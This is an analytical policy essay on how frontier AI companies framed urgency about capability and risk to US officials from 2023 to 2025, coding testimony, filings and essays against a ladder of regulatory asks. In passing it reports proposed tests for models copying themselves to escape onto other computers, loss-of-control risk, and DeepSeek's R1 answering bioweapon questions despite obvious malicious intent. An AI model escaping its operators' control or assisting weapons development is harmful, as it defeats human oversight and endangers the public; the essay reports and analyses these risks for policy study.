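# Capability urgency and risk urgency in what AI companies tell governments

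## What separates urgency about capability from urgency about risk?

Artificial intelligence (AI) companies make two kinds of urgent appeal to governments, and a company can make both in one speech. A company expresses *capability urgency* when it tells officials that transformative AI is near and that they must act because of it, whatever action it requests. Transformative AI means AI that could change the economy and society as much as the industrial revolution did. A company expresses *risk urgency* when it tells officials that AI's dangers are near enough, or serious enough, to need binding rules soon. Binding rules are legal duties on developers, backed by a penalty or a power to stop them.

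The most relevant companies are the frontier developers, which train the most capable general-purpose models. They include OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT; Anthropic, which makes Claude; Google DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory; Meta, which owns Facebook; and xAI, which Elon Musk founded. Since 2023, these companies and their executives have testified to legislators, filed comments with agencies, published policy essays and taken sides on bills. Some have also put money into elections.

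Critics accuse AI developers of opposite faults. The *inflation critique* is that developers made officials believe AI was more powerful, or closer, than the evidence warranted. The *deflation critique* is that they left officials less worried about danger, or less ready to legislate, than the evidence warranted.

### Why officials rely on developers for facts

Both critiques matter because officials often cannot check what a company tells them. Once a model is released, users report faults, researchers run their own tests, journalists write about it and rivals look for weaknesses. Officials have no such outside evidence about a model that only the developer's staff can use. Kwon and Casper (2026), in *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation*, contrast this with nuclear power, where government inspectors work on site, and with medicine, where drug makers hand over trial protocols before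 and during testing. Even after release, developers know things about a model that officials don't. Policymakers lack information about the data used, the safety problems that arose during development and the results of internal tests, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), an expert review of the science.

AI developers see new models only shortly before the public does, but this early access informs their forecasts. When a developer tells a senator what is coming, the developer may already have used it. *Under the Radar*, a paper from the America First Policy Institute, a think tank sympathetic to the Trump administration, estimates that the best undisclosed models of early 2026 were about two months ahead of public ones. The institute is arguing for government access to such models, so it has a reason to stress the gap. Still, its example is easy to verify. OpenAI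 announced its o3 model in December 2024 and released it four months later. Safe Superintelligence, a company that OpenAI co-founder Ilya Sutskever helped start, is an extreme case because it has never released a model.

By May 2026, Google DeepMind, Microsoft, xAI, Anthropic and OpenAI had agreed to let the US Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation test models before release, according to SecureWorld's *Major U.S. AI Labs Now Subject to Pre-Release Government Security Reviews* (2026). An executive order the next month set up another voluntary review, lasting up to 30 days. But the America First Policy Institute notes that this review applies to models that companies plan to release, and that it is unclear whether officials get access to models still in development. In October the government had still not published the framework, and Conner (2026), in *The Many Open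 Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System*, could not establish which models it covers.

State law goes a little further. California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act both address internal use, and developers must send regulators confidential summaries of the risks. Kwon and Casper point out that the regulator receives the company's summary rather than the test data behind it, and cannot independently verify the summary. Specialists also don't agree on what a fuller account would contain. *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (2026) proposes four headings (capabilities, usage, safety measures and governance) because existing guidance leaves the question open.

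In the best available count, business commenters supplied less evidence to officials than others did in public comments of equal length. *Honest Brokers in AI Regulation* (Tran, Gueorguieva and colleagues, 2026) extracted the evidence from 2,664 public comments on 40 federal AI proposals and requests for information. Universities, governments and civil society groups supplied more research and more legal sources. Scholars use the term *information capture* for companies swamping officials with technical material. It is a form of regulatory capture, which is the bending of rules or regulators towards the interests of the firms they are meant to govern. The paper found little support for the idea that public comments alone are a route to capture.

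That result reduces the worry but doesn't remove it. Frontier developers have an advantage because they can cite facts that nobody else can, such as facts about their unreleased models. Tran and colleagues counted citations and grouped all businesses together, so a developer's remark about such a model would barely affect their results.

### Forecast, danger claim and ask

What a company tells officials about advanced AI can have up to three parts. A *forecast* is a claim about what AI will be able to do and by when. A *danger claim* is about the harm that could follow, how likely it is and how soon. The *ask* is the action the company requests from government. A senator may be unable to check the forecast and only partly able to check the danger claim. But anyone can read a proposed law and see whether it puts an enforceable duty on developers, so the ask is the main way to tell the two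 urgencies apart.

Some texts contain all three parts and express both kinds of urgency. In *Policy on the AI Exponential* (June 2026), Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, forecast that "a country of geniuses in a datacenter" was likely within a year or two if current trends held. He claimed that AI already posed real risks to cybersecurity and that biological risks might soon follow. He asked for mandatory outside testing and for the government to have the power to block models that present unacceptable risks.

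Other texts describe a danger but request no enforceable rule, only research, voluntary pledges or nothing. This is a *warning without a binding ask*. *Pacing the Frontier* (July 2026), a statement from 1,386 employees of frontier companies, is an example. It has a forecast (the companies believe they could be close to automating AI research) and a grave danger claim (capabilities might outrun anyone's ability to understand or control them). It asks the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for pacing that research, but this would not require developers to do anything. Because it comes from employees, the statement is weak evidence of what their employers want.

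Risk urgency also depends on timing. A company that favours binding rules "once the risks are clearer" has said there is a danger and named a remedy, but it has not expressed risk urgency, because it is not asking for rules soon.

### A ladder of asks

AI companies' requests to governments differ in how tightly they would constrain the company making the request. *An Instrument to Evaluate Governance Proposals* (Carvão, Adler and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes policies that enable an activity from policies that restrict it. On the scale below, the lowest level covers enabling policies, and the higher levels are increasingly restrictive.

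| Rung, weakest first | What the company requests | Legal duty on developers? |
|---|---|---|
| Government support for the industry | Faster permits, electricity, public contracts, research money | No |
| Voluntary pledges | Promises to test models, share information or publish safety plans | No |
| Transparency rules | A duty to disclose safety plans, tests or incidents | Yes, but with no safety standard to meet |
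| Mandatory outside testing | A duty to submit models to qualified outsiders | Yes |
| Power to block a release | Authority for government to stop or reverse a release | Yes |
| Limits on the pace of development | Limits on how fast developers may advance capabilities | Yes, if government enforces them |

The important distinction is between pledges and transparency rules, because a pledge gives officials no remedy if a company fails to keep it. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (2025) scored companies on promises they had made to the Biden administration. One promise was to share information with government, and for IBM's Granite models the paper found no sustained mechanism for doing so. At a summit in Seoul in 2024, the French developer Mistral and the Chinese developer Z.ai signed commitments that include publishing a safety framework. Neither had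 published one two years later, according to the *AI Safety Index* (2026), a scorecard from the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns to reduce large-scale risks from AI.

A transparency rule lets regulators act against a developer only for failing to disclose. SB 53 and the RAISE Act require developers to make disclosures, but regulators cannot halt a release or demand that a company make its model safer, according to the law and policy journal Just Security. A developer could in principle report an alarming test result on time and in full, and release the model anyway.

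Amodei's June proposal would rule out that possibility for the largest models. Outside testers would examine them for four risks: cyberattack, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated research that speeds up the other three. By September he had moved to the strongest measures. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) called for frontier companies in democratic countries to coordinate on limiting the rate of "unchecked AI progress", with government support where the law makes this difficult. He proposed that they then attempt to reach an agreement with authoritarian states.

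Calls for strong measures need to be read together with their conditions. The Future of Life Institute notes that Anthropic and OpenAI have both endorsed having the option to slow or pause development, but only if well-resourced companies in several countries, including the United States and China, stop at the same time on verifiable terms, so neither company would have to move first. An executive can endorse the strongest measures at little risk if nobody expects the conditions to be met.

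Two common requests do not fit neatly on any rung. Export controls on chips bind the firms that sell them, so a developer that asks for these controls has not asked for a binding rule on developers, even if it gives safety as the reason. Preemption, meaning federal law or action that overrides or blocks state laws on AI, takes rules away. A record of a preemption request has to include the federal rule the company offers in exchange, or state that it offers none.

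The ladder measures only constraint, so a higher rung is not always better policy or a sacrifice for the company that proposes it. Carvão and colleagues recall the economist George Stigler's argument that regulation often serves the firms it covers, since they have far more at stake in its details than the public does. An expensive testing regime, for example, might suit a rich incumbent well. This is a reason to ask who gains from a rule, but that question is separate from how urgently a company pressed for it.

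### One letter with two endings

Here is an invented letter from an imaginary developer to a senator, with each sentence coded.

| Sentence | Coding |
|---|---|
| "Within two years we expect our models to do most of the work of a research scientist." | Forecast |
| "Developers abroad are only months behind us." | Forecast, about rivals |
| "The same models could help a small group to make a biological weapon." | Danger claim |
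| "Congress cannot afford to wait until next session." | Call to act soon; its meaning depends on the ask |
| "We therefore ask you to sponsor a bill that speeds up permits for data centers and power lines." | Ask: government support, the lowest rung |

The letter expresses capability urgency. It also warns about biological weapons but makes no binding request to address them, since faster permits would do nothing about them. If the first four sentences stayed the same and the last became "We therefore ask you to sponsor a bill that makes every developer submit such models to outside testers before release, with fines for any that refuse," the request would be for mandatory outside testing, and the letter would express risk urgency. It would still express capability urgency as well, because the forecast remains. The unchanged fourth sentence would shift the most in meaning, from saying that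 Congress can't wait to build to saying that it can't wait to regulate.

Less drastic edits are harder to code. If the company asks for more federal money for biosecurity research, that is a sensible response to the danger it describes, but the letter is still a warning that requests no binding rules. If it asks for "one national law, in place of all state laws on AI, under which developers publish their safety plans", the request should be coded as both a transparency rule and preemption. Such a law would change little if the states require only disclosure, but if a state is about to require outside tests, it would reduce what developers could be required to do.

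### What would count as "consistently" and "muted"

The charge that developers *consistently* pressed capability urgency and *muted* risk urgency needs a standard that the evidence could fail to meet. To count as consistent, a firm should have tied a near-term forecast to a call for action in what it told officials in each year since 2023, and in its testimony and formal filings as well as its most prominent essays. To apply to the industry, the charge should hold for most of the five firms, not just the most vocal one.

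A company's warning can be called "muted" only if the company has some reason to give it. The Future of Life Institute records that Mistral's chief executive, Arthur Mensch, has called warnings of extreme risk "distraction tactics", so his company's silence on the subject looks like disagreement. The same silence would need explaining if it came from a firm whose leaders have publicly described AI as a threat to human survival.

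One baseline is the firm's own past. If its forecasts grew shorter while it asked governments for weaker measures, that suggests it muted its urgency about risk; if it asked for stronger ones, that suggests the opposite. But the technology changed over the same years, which complicates the comparison. Amodei says that in 2023 and 2024 Anthropic could not tell what form the risks would take, and settled on transparency because it feared writing useless rules. That account serves the company but is not unreasonable, and a comparison over time cannot show whether it is true.

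Comparing a company's public essays, testimony, formal filings, positions on bills, and political spending avoids the problem, because the state of the technology is the same for all of them in any given month. If a chief executive writes an essay calling for power to block releases while the firm's lobbyists oppose a disclosure bill, new evidence about AI cannot account for the difference. Some variation is innocent, however. A filing may leave out danger because the agency didn't ask about it.

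The remaining comparison is between firms responding to the same bill at the same time, under the same political conditions. If one developer endorses a rule that another calls unworkable, it is harder to believe that no developer could operate under it. The firms' businesses differ, though, and a rule that is cheap for a company selling access to its models may be costly for one that gives them away.

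Muting itself has three meanings, and each calls for its own evidence:

- *Leaving danger out.* The letter without its third sentence would be an example. The evidence is the text, set against what the firm has said elsewhere.
- *Mentioning danger without a binding ask.* The evidence is the rung.
- *Opposing a rule.* The evidence is a position on a particular bill, or money spent against its supporters.

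Failing to disclose a risk is different from opposing a law to address it, and a critic who conflates the two could fault almost any company. An executive who tells a Senate committee that AI might kill everyone has disclosed the risk, even if the company then lobbies against the only bill under consideration. The Future of Life Institute tracks leaders' warnings and companies' positions on legislation as separate indicators, so readers can compare them. It concludes that leaders' public messaging diverges from commercial conduct and legislative stance at Google DeepMind, OpenAI and xAI. Its grades need some care because only companies that advocate stronger safety standards can get the top mark, so a firm with an honest objection to a bill will score badly. Opposition to a single bill is also weak evidence against a firm, which may prefer a different binding rule. A firm that opposes every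 binding rule on offer and proposes no equally binding alternative is much harder to defend.

It is also hard to attribute positions to individual companies. The Computer & Communications Industry Association, a trade group to which Google and Meta belong, opposed an Illinois safety bill in 2026, but members do not always share an association's view. OpenAI's co-founder Greg Brockman helped to found a political fund that fights what it calls burdensome regulation, but OpenAI says it does not itself finance such funds. Such evidence is weaker than a letter from the company itself. It is still useful because executives' private conversations with officials leave almost no record, and positions on bills and political spending are the closest outsiders can get to them.

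## What did companies ask of officials in 2023 and 2024?

In May 2023, about six months after OpenAI released ChatGPT, a US Senate Judiciary subcommittee began a series of hearings on AI. Over the next ten weeks, the chief executives of OpenAI and Anthropic testified under oath at these hearings. In the same period, the leading developers published essays, signed a joint warning and made pledges to the White House.

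### A licence that government could take away

In his opening statement on 16 May 2023, Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, suggested that the government "might consider" licensing and testing requirements for models above some level of capability (Hendrix, 2023, *Transcript: Senate Judiciary Subcommittee Hearing on Oversight of AI*). He was more definite under questioning. When Senator Lindsey Graham asked whether a licensing agency should be able to put a company out of business by revoking its licence, Altman agreed. Senator John Kennedy later asked each witness for two or three reforms, and Altman proposed a new agency that would license any effort "above a certain scale of capabilities" and could withdraw the licence. He also wanted independent audits, and tests that a model must pass before deployment, including one for whether it can copy itself and escape onto other computers. On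 the ladder of asks, Altman's proposal counts as a power to block a release.

Senator Dick Durbin said he could not recall large companies ever pleading with senators to regulate them. But IBM's witness, Christina Montgomery, wanted rules for particular uses of AI. When Graham asked whether a new agency should regulate the technology itself, she said she didn't think so, though she softened this later in the hearing. Altman was asking for more than IBM would readily support.

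In his 2023 Senate testimony, Sam Altman made almost no forecast. He called GPT-4, OpenAI's best model at the time, "a tool, not a creature", and told Senator Mazie Hirono that the models of the time did not need a licensing scheme. He wanted one for artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that matches people at most intellectual work, and was unsure how long AGI would take to arrive. He therefore made a demanding request while expressing little capability urgency, the reverse of what critics allege.

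The vagueness about timing also weakens Altman's testimony as evidence of risk urgency. Congress could have created the agency in 2023 and set its threshold above every existing model, so that OpenAI needed no licence for anything it sold. Altman suggested basing the threshold on the computing power used to build a model or, preferably, on what the model can do, such as helping to create new biological agents. He wanted lighter treatment for start-ups, researchers and open-source projects. He also rejected a six-month pause in development, though he expected developers would sometimes need to stop when they found something they did not understand. But he never asked Congress to wait before creating the agency. On balance, the testimony expresses risk urgency about future models.

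Altman was least forthcoming about the danger itself. The subcommittee's chairman, Senator Richard Blumenthal, read out Altman's earlier statement that superhuman machine intelligence was probably the greatest threat to humanity's continued existence. Blumenthal supposed that Altman might have had jobs in mind and asked for his biggest nightmare, and Altman talked about jobs. Gary Marcus, an AI researcher and critic testifying beside him, pointed out that Altman hadn't named his worst fear. Altman then said he feared the industry could cause "significant harm to the world", but he didn't mention extinction.

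### Extinction, in writing

Altman was much blunter in writing six days later. In OpenAI's *Governance of superintelligence* (2023), he and his co-founders Greg Brockman and Ilya Sutskever wrote that AI could conceivably exceed expert skill in most fields within ten years, and they cited "the possibility of existential risk". They suggested that governments could merge the leading projects, or that developers could agree to limit how much frontier capabilities grow each year. They also thought the world would eventually need something like the International Atomic Energy Agency, with authority to inspect AI systems, require audits and restrict deployment.

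These ideas are at the top of the ladder, but OpenAI put no date on them. OpenAI suggested that companies could start by voluntarily adopting some of what the agency might one day require, and that individual countries could follow. Under the heading "What's not in scope", it said that companies and open-source projects should be free to build models below "a significant capability threshold" without licences or audits. It considered the risks of existing systems similar to those of other internet technologies.

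A good argument for such a limit is that licensing every chatbot would burden firms whose products could not cause a catastrophe. But the limit also exempted everything OpenAI was selling, and the essay did not define the threshold. Officials who accepted the whole proposal in May 2023 would have had no new duties to impose on any model then in use.

On 30 May Altman signed the Center for AI Safety's *Statement on AI Risk*, a 22-word sentence declaring that reducing the risk of extinction from AI "should be a global priority" alongside risks such as pandemics and nuclear war. Other signatories included Amodei; Demis Hassabis, the chief executive of Google DeepMind; James Manyika, a senior vice president at Google; and Kevin Scott, Microsoft's chief technology officer. Meta's leaders had not signed, according to the center's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023).

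The sentence is a warning of grave danger, with no forecast and no request. The center, a nonprofit, wanted to make severe risks easier to discuss, so the lack of a policy proposal does not show that the signatories opposed one. Their signatures are more useful as a baseline for judging any later silence, because the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind had all acknowledged the possibility of human extinction.

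### The White House pledges and Amodei's testimony

On 21 July 2023 the Biden administration announced pledges from Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. In the White House's *Voluntary Commitments from Leading Artificial Intelligence Companies* (2023), they promised to test their systems before release, partly with independent experts, and to share information about risks with governments and one another. They also promised to protect unreleased model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model), help outsiders report vulnerabilities, and develop ways to mark AI-generated content. The document contains no penalty for breaking these promises, and it does not commit a company to withhold a model that tests badly.

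The administration sought these pledges, so they reveal little about what the companies would have asked for unprompted. The White House announced in the same document that it would pursue bipartisan legislation, and did not present the pledges as a replacement for law. Four days later, Blumenthal called the commitments "unspecific and unenforceable" at a hearing recorded in Hendrix's *Transcript: Senate Hearing on Principles for AI Regulation* (2023).

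Amodei, whose company had made the pledges, told that hearing that "private action is not enough". His forecast was far more specific than Altman's. In *Written Testimony of Dario Amodei, Ph.D.* (2023), he estimated an AI system's power by multiplying the number of chips used to train it, their speed and the effectiveness of its algorithms. He estimated that the number of chips was growing two to five times a year, chip speed was doubling every one to two years, and algorithmic efficiency was doubling every year. Together, those rates give growth of roughly 6 to 20 times a year.

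That arithmetic describes what goes into a model, but it can't show when a model will be able to help someone make a weapon. Amodei based that forecast on a six-month study of biology that Anthropic had conducted with biosecurity experts. They examined steps in causing biological harm that require specialist knowledge not found on Google or in textbooks. Existing systems could fill in some of these steps, "but incompletely and unreliably". Amodei extrapolated from this and saw a substantial risk that AI would fill in all the missing pieces within two to three years unless developers and governments put safeguards in place.

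Senators had little means of checking this claim, the most alarming in the hearing, because it came from the company's own unpublished work. Amodei described the findings only in outline and offered senators more detail in private. Such secrecy is reasonable for research on weapons.

He asked for binding rules. He said new models "should have to pass a rigorous battery of safety tests" during development and before release, and frontier developers should have to meet strict cybersecurity standards. He suggested that the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a federal measurement agency, oversee the tests. He accepted that these standards could slow AI development considerably, and thought a slowdown might be necessary. A test that models must pass amounts to a power to block releases, because a developer cannot sell a model that fails.

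Amodei expressed capability urgency and risk urgency together, and senators responded to the risk. Reuters reported in *US senators express bipartisan alarm about AI, focusing on biological attack* (2023) that both Democrats and Republicans voiced alarm at the possibility of a biological attack.

### Google, Microsoft and Meta

The other large developers took different positions. Microsoft's was close to that of OpenAI, in which it had invested heavily. Its May 2023 report, *Governing AI*, proposed a new regulator to license highly capable models, and Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, supported licensing before the same Senate subcommittee that September.

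Google was more reserved. In June 2023 it told the Commerce Department that it would rather have a central body such as NIST advise existing regulators than have Congress create a "Department of AI". Executives at Google and Google DeepMind had signed the extinction statement weeks earlier, and the powers their company wanted government to have were modest next to the danger they had acknowledged. This doesn't prove that Google played down the risk to officials, because existing regulators can impose binding rules and a company might honestly doubt that a new agency would do it better.

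Meta disagreed about the danger. Yann LeCun, then its chief AI scientist, publicly dismissed the fear that AI would take over the world. Mark Zuckerberg, its chief executive, argued in *Open Source AI Is the Path Forward* (July 2024) that openly released models would be safer than closed ones and would help the United States compete with China. Meta's absence from the extinction statement is consistent with these views, so it is poor evidence that the company was hiding a concern.

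### What changed in 2024

Companies were already citing competition with China in 2023. Altman warned senators that poorly designed rules could slow American industry and let China or another country move ahead. Amodei argued that giving up the technology would hand its power to adversaries, but he also used the American lead as a reason to regulate. If the United States secured its supply of chips, he said, it would have enough "breathing room to impose rigorous standards" on its own companies.

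Altman used the same rivalry differently in *Who Will Control the Future of AI?*, a July 2024 opinion article for the *Washington Post*. He presented a choice between a democratic vision of AI, led by the United States, and an authoritarian one. He asked for better security at AI companies, large investments in data centers and power, and clear policy on exports and foreign investment. He also called for international norms focused on safety, with the nuclear agency as one possible model, but did not mention the domestic licensing agency.

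Altman's forecast had hardly changed. In his September 2024 essay *The Intelligence Age*, he wrote that superintelligence was possible in "a few thousand days". Three thousand days from then would be late 2032, close to the end of the ten-year horizon that OpenAI had given in May 2023. He had mainly changed which danger he put first and what he wanted government to do about it.

Amodei also turned to AI's benefits in 2024, but Anthropic continued to ask for rules. His essay *Machines of Loving Grace*, published that October, suggested that powerful AI could arrive as early as 2026 and might compress 50 to 100 years of progress in biology into 5 to 10. He wanted democracies to form a coalition, stay ahead in AI and restrict their adversaries' access to chips. He acknowledged that the essay focused on benefits, and he thought most people underestimated the risks as well. The essay was for general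 readers, so it is weaker evidence of what Anthropic told officials than a policy document from the same month.

That document was Anthropic's *The case for targeted regulation*, dated 31 October 2024. It urged governments to act on AI policy within eighteen months, that is, by the end of April 2026. To show how fast models were improving, Anthropic cited a test of real-world coding problems on which the best score it listed had risen from 1.96% to 49% in a year. On the hardest section of a graduate-level science test, scores had risen from 38.8% to 77.3%, compared with 81.2% for human experts. Anthropic admitted that a frontier model still added relatively little to what a would-be weapon maker could get from existing software and the internet, but said that this help was growing rapidly and that the world was now "substantially closer" to the dangers it had predicted in 2023.

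Yet Anthropic's main request was weaker than Amodei's in 2023, because it no longer included a compulsory pass mark. Anthropic wanted a law requiring developers to publish safety policies and risk evaluations, with some means of verifying them. It recognised that disclosure alone would let a company "simply declare very weak safety and security practices", so it also wanted regulators to encourage stronger ones. It left the mechanism open, but suggested that regulators might specify standards each policy must meet. A firm standard of this kind could have been nearly as strict as the pass mark.

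A company that predicts danger sooner while asking for less fits the pattern that would suggest muting. Amodei later explained that the risks were still too unclear for useful rules. That explains a preference for flexibility but doesn't fully explain the change, because in 2023 he had already told senators that the science of testing was in its infancy and had still asked for compulsory tests, along with money to improve them. The 2024 post contains a more practical reason. Anthropic noted that a California safety bill, SB 1047, had failed to win enough support, and said it was looking for a proposal that "a critical mass of stakeholders" could get behind.

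### Does "muted" fit these years?

The table codes the main statements by the three parts that an appeal to officials can have.

| Statement | Forecast | Danger claim | Strongest ask |
|---|---|---|---|
| Altman's Senate testimony, May 2023 | AGI, at an unknown date | Significant harm to the world | Revocable licences for future models |
| OpenAI, May 2023 | Superhuman skill in most fields, conceivably within ten years | Existential risk | International inspections or a limit on pace, eventually |
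| Extinction statement, May 2023 | None | Extinction | None |
| White House pledges, July 2023 | None | Biosecurity, cybersecurity and societal harms | Voluntary pledges only |
| Amodei, July 2023 | Major scientific ability in two to three years | Large-scale biological attack | Tests that models must pass before release |
| Altman's *Washington Post* article, July 2024 | Rapid progress | Authoritarian control of AI | Infrastructure, security, export policy and international norms |
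| *Machines of Loving Grace*, October 2024 | Powerful AI, possibly by 2026 | Authoritarian control; other risks mostly set aside | A coalition of democracies and limits on chip exports |
| Anthropic, October 2024 | Serious risks soon | Cyberattacks and weapons of mass destruction | Transparency rules, plus incentives for stronger safety plans |

The charge that companies muted risk does not fit 2023, and the Senate testimony is the strongest early evidence against it. Two chief executives told legislators under oath that AI could do serious harm, and both asked for rules that could keep their own products off the market. Microsoft asked for something similar. Altman was evasive about extinction, but that is weak evidence for the charge because he had published and signed warnings about it by the end of the month.

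Companies also risked little by asking for regulation in these years. Congress created no licensing agency in either year, so neither company had to operate under the regulation it had requested. The EU's AI Act and SB 1047 were a harder test of companies' support for regulation because they were actual proposals.

In 2024 the charge fits OpenAI better than Anthropic. Anthropic moved down the ladder but still named the danger, set a deadline and asked for a legal duty on developers. Altman's best-known policy article of the year gave officials a reason to hurry but proposed no binding rule for companies like his. A newspaper article is weaker evidence than testimony, and one article cannot establish a company's policy. But between May 2023 and July 2024, Altman went from presenting China as a risk that regulators should bear in mind to presenting it as the main reason for government to act.

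## What did companies tell Washington in 2025?

In early 2025 Washington was less receptive to warnings about AI than it had been in 2023. President Trump rescinded the Biden administration's executive order on AI in January. In February, Vice President JD Vance told a summit in Paris that the future of AI would not be won "by hand-wringing about safety". That month the White House also asked the public what to include in its AI Action Plan. According to the official page for the consultation, NITRD's *Comments Received in Response to: Request for Information*, the plan's purpose was to sustain American "AI dominance" and to keep "unnecessarily burdensome requirements" from hampering private companies. The page has 10,068 responses.

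The National Science Foundation's *Request for Information on the Development of an Artificial Intelligence (AI) Action Plan* (2025), which opened the consultation, welcomed comments on any relevant policy topic and included risks, regulation and safety standards among its examples. Companies may have said little about danger because the government seemed uninterested in it, but given that invitation, this is only a partial excuse.

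OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and Meta all responded. The entries for Microsoft and Meta are based on two press accounts, PYMNTS's *What Amazon, Meta, Uber, Anthropic and Others Want in the US AI Action Plan* (2025) and Platformer's *America crafts an AI action plan* (2025). "Off the ladder" marks requests that would neither support the industry directly nor put a duty on developers.

| Company | Timeline stated | Dangers named | Asks, by rung |
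|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | "Approaches" AGI, with no date; China aims to lead by 2030 | Chinese AI, at length; cyberattacks and weapons of mass destruction, briefly | *Support:* power, data centers, federal contracts, freedom to train on copyrighted work. *Voluntary pledges:* an optional testing partnership. *Off the ladder:* preemption; chip exports to more countries |
| Anthropic | Powerful AI as soon as late 2026 or 2027 | Biological weapons, cyberattacks, theft of models, economic upheaval | *Support:* power, federal use of AI, government testing capacity. *Voluntary pledges:* more sharing of information. *Mandatory testing:* only if evidence shows critical risks. *Off the ladder:* tighter chip export controls |
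| Google | "Progress toward" AGI, with no date | Cyberattacks and weapons of mass destruction, briefly | *Support:* energy, research, federal contracts, access to training data. *Voluntary pledges:* technical evaluations and safety protocols. *Off the ladder:* preemption; looser export rules; limits on liability and disclosure |
| Microsoft | None reported | Deepfake fraud, cyberattacks | *Support:* electricity, data centers, public data, training for workers. *Off the ladder:* laws against deepfake fraud |
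| Meta | None reported | Authoritarian values spreading through Chinese AI | *Support:* federal use of open models, freedom to train on copyrighted work. *Off the ladder:* no export controls on open models; relief from differing state rules |

The only request for a binding safety rule on frontier developers came from Anthropic, and it was conditional.

### Anthropic's forecast and what it wanted done

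In its filing of 6 March, Anthropic (2025) defined "powerful AI" as a system that matches or exceeds Nobel Prize winners in most disciplines. Such a system could also use any interface that a person uses for digital work, reason on its own for hours, days or weeks, and control laboratory equipment. Anthropic expected that these systems "could emerge as soon as late 2026 or 2027".

Anthropic stated the forecast with varying confidence. The filing's introduction said that powerful AI "will be built during this Administration", which ends in January 2029. In a public post about the filing, Anthropic said it expected powerful AI to emerge in late 2026 or early 2027, and cited Amodei's essay *Machines of Loving Grace*, which had offered 2026 only as an early possibility. The post's "we expect" gives a likely date, which makes it a firmer forecast than the filing's "as soon as", which gives only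 the earliest plausible date.

Much of what Anthropic asked for would help companies build or sell AI. It projected that by 2027 training a single frontier model would take about five gigawatts of power, roughly the output of five large nuclear reactors, so it proposed a national target of 50 additional gigawatts for the AI industry by then. It also wanted the government to find every case where federal employees process text, images, audio or video, and to add AI to that work.

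Anthropic's most detailed requests concerned chips. It wanted the government to stop Nvidia from selling China the H20, a chip designed to fall just outside existing export controls. Under a rule the Biden administration had issued in January, buyers in most countries could order up to 1,700 of Nvidia's more powerful H100 chips, worth about $40 million, without a licence. Anthropic thought smugglers could exploit this exemption and wanted the limit lowered.

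Anthropic also told the government that its newest model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, showed "concerning improvements" in its capacity to support aspects of biological weapons development. Anthropic had found this in its own tests and confirmed it in voluntary exercises with the American and British AI safety institutes. It also reported that R1, a model the Chinese company DeepSeek had released in January, answered most questions about making biological weapons even when the malicious purpose was obvious, though Anthropic did not consider R1 itself a direct threat to national security.

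On this basis, Anthropic argued that the government should be able to test AI models. It asked the administration to preserve the US AI Safety Institute, have NIST develop national security tests with help from the intelligence agencies, obtain classified computing facilities to run them, and hire a team with technical and security expertise. If the evidence then showed critical risks to national security, Anthropic said, developers "should be required" to test for them. It did not say in the filing who would run the compulsory tests or what would happen to a model that failed.

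Under the definition of risk urgency, a rule that depends on later evidence does not count as a call for binding rules soon. In March 2025 Anthropic expressed strong capability urgency alongside a serious warning, but its request for a binding rule was weaker than its earlier ones. Amodei had wanted compulsory tests in 2023, and Anthropic had wanted a disclosure law in 2024. In its March filing, Anthropic cited the 2024 proposal in a footnote, but in the main text it asked the administration only to "encourage" companies to share more.

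Anthropic has a reasonable defence. Officials can't enforce a testing rule without people who can test models, and in March 2025 they were at risk of losing the few they had. Meyer (2025) pointed out in *American AI companies have very different ideas about regulation and how best to thwart China* that the administration's mass firings had hit both NIST and the safety institute. Asking to save the institute therefore went against the administration's direction.

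Anthropic raised transparency again in July, when the White House published its plan. It welcomed the plan's sections on infrastructure and safety testing but called export controls and transparency standards "crucial next steps". Amodei later recalled that the company advocated a federal transparency standard in 2025. It did, but not in its formal submission in March, when the White House was deciding what to put in the plan.

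### OpenAI, China and the states

OpenAI's filing, signed on 13 March by the company's vice president for global affairs (Lehane, 2025), also expressed capability urgency but gave no date for AGI. It offered three "scaling principles" to support the claim that AGI was approaching. The first was that a model's intelligence roughly equals the logarithm of the resources used to train and run it. Each equal step in intelligence therefore requires multiplying the resources by the same factor, so progress gets steadily more expensive. The second was that the cost of using a given level of AI was falling about tenfold every year, which eased that problem. The third was that computers were overtaking people on new tests within one or two years, down from twenty. OpenAI cited no evidence for these principles beyond its own work.

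OpenAI's filing gave only one date for a future contest, saying that China's Communist Party was "determined to overtake us by 2030". OpenAI did not predict that China would succeed. It conceded that DeepSeek's R1 was at best on a par with several American models, but argued that R1 mattered because it showed that the American lead was narrow and shrinking.

OpenAI then cited competition with China to support nearly everything it wanted. It said that if the United States did not build data centers quickly, investors would fund Chinese-backed projects instead. If courts or legislators stopped American developers from training on copyrighted material while Chinese developers used it freely, OpenAI argued, "the race for AI is effectively over". It also said state laws would help China because states could enforce them more easily against American companies than against Chinese ones.

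The point about enforcement has some merit, since an American state has little power over a developer in China that puts a model online for anyone to download. But the same reasoning would count against any binding American rule, including the federal licence Altman proposed in 2023.

OpenAI described a federal partnership that companies could join on a "purely voluntary and optional basis". It did not propose any binding rule to replace the state laws. Companies that joined would let the government test their models and learn about risks. In return they would get intelligence about threats, an easier path to federal contracts, and "liability protections including preemption" from state rules on the security of frontier models. OpenAI acknowledged in a footnote that preemption would require an act of Congress.

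The government would have gained little from this exchange. Meyer observed that most of the top companies, including OpenAI, had already promised the Biden administration such cooperation, and that OpenAI had been "loudly calling for AI legislation" a year or two earlier. The new proposal offered the same voluntary cooperation but would have removed the states' power to do more.

OpenAI cited 781 AI-related bills that state legislators had introduced that year as evidence that the states were a problem. The figure overstated the burden because it counted proposals, many of which would never pass. It also included every kind of AI bill, while the preemption OpenAI described covered only rules on the security of frontier models. OpenAI's only example was California's SB 1047, which Governor Gavin Newsom had vetoed six months earlier.

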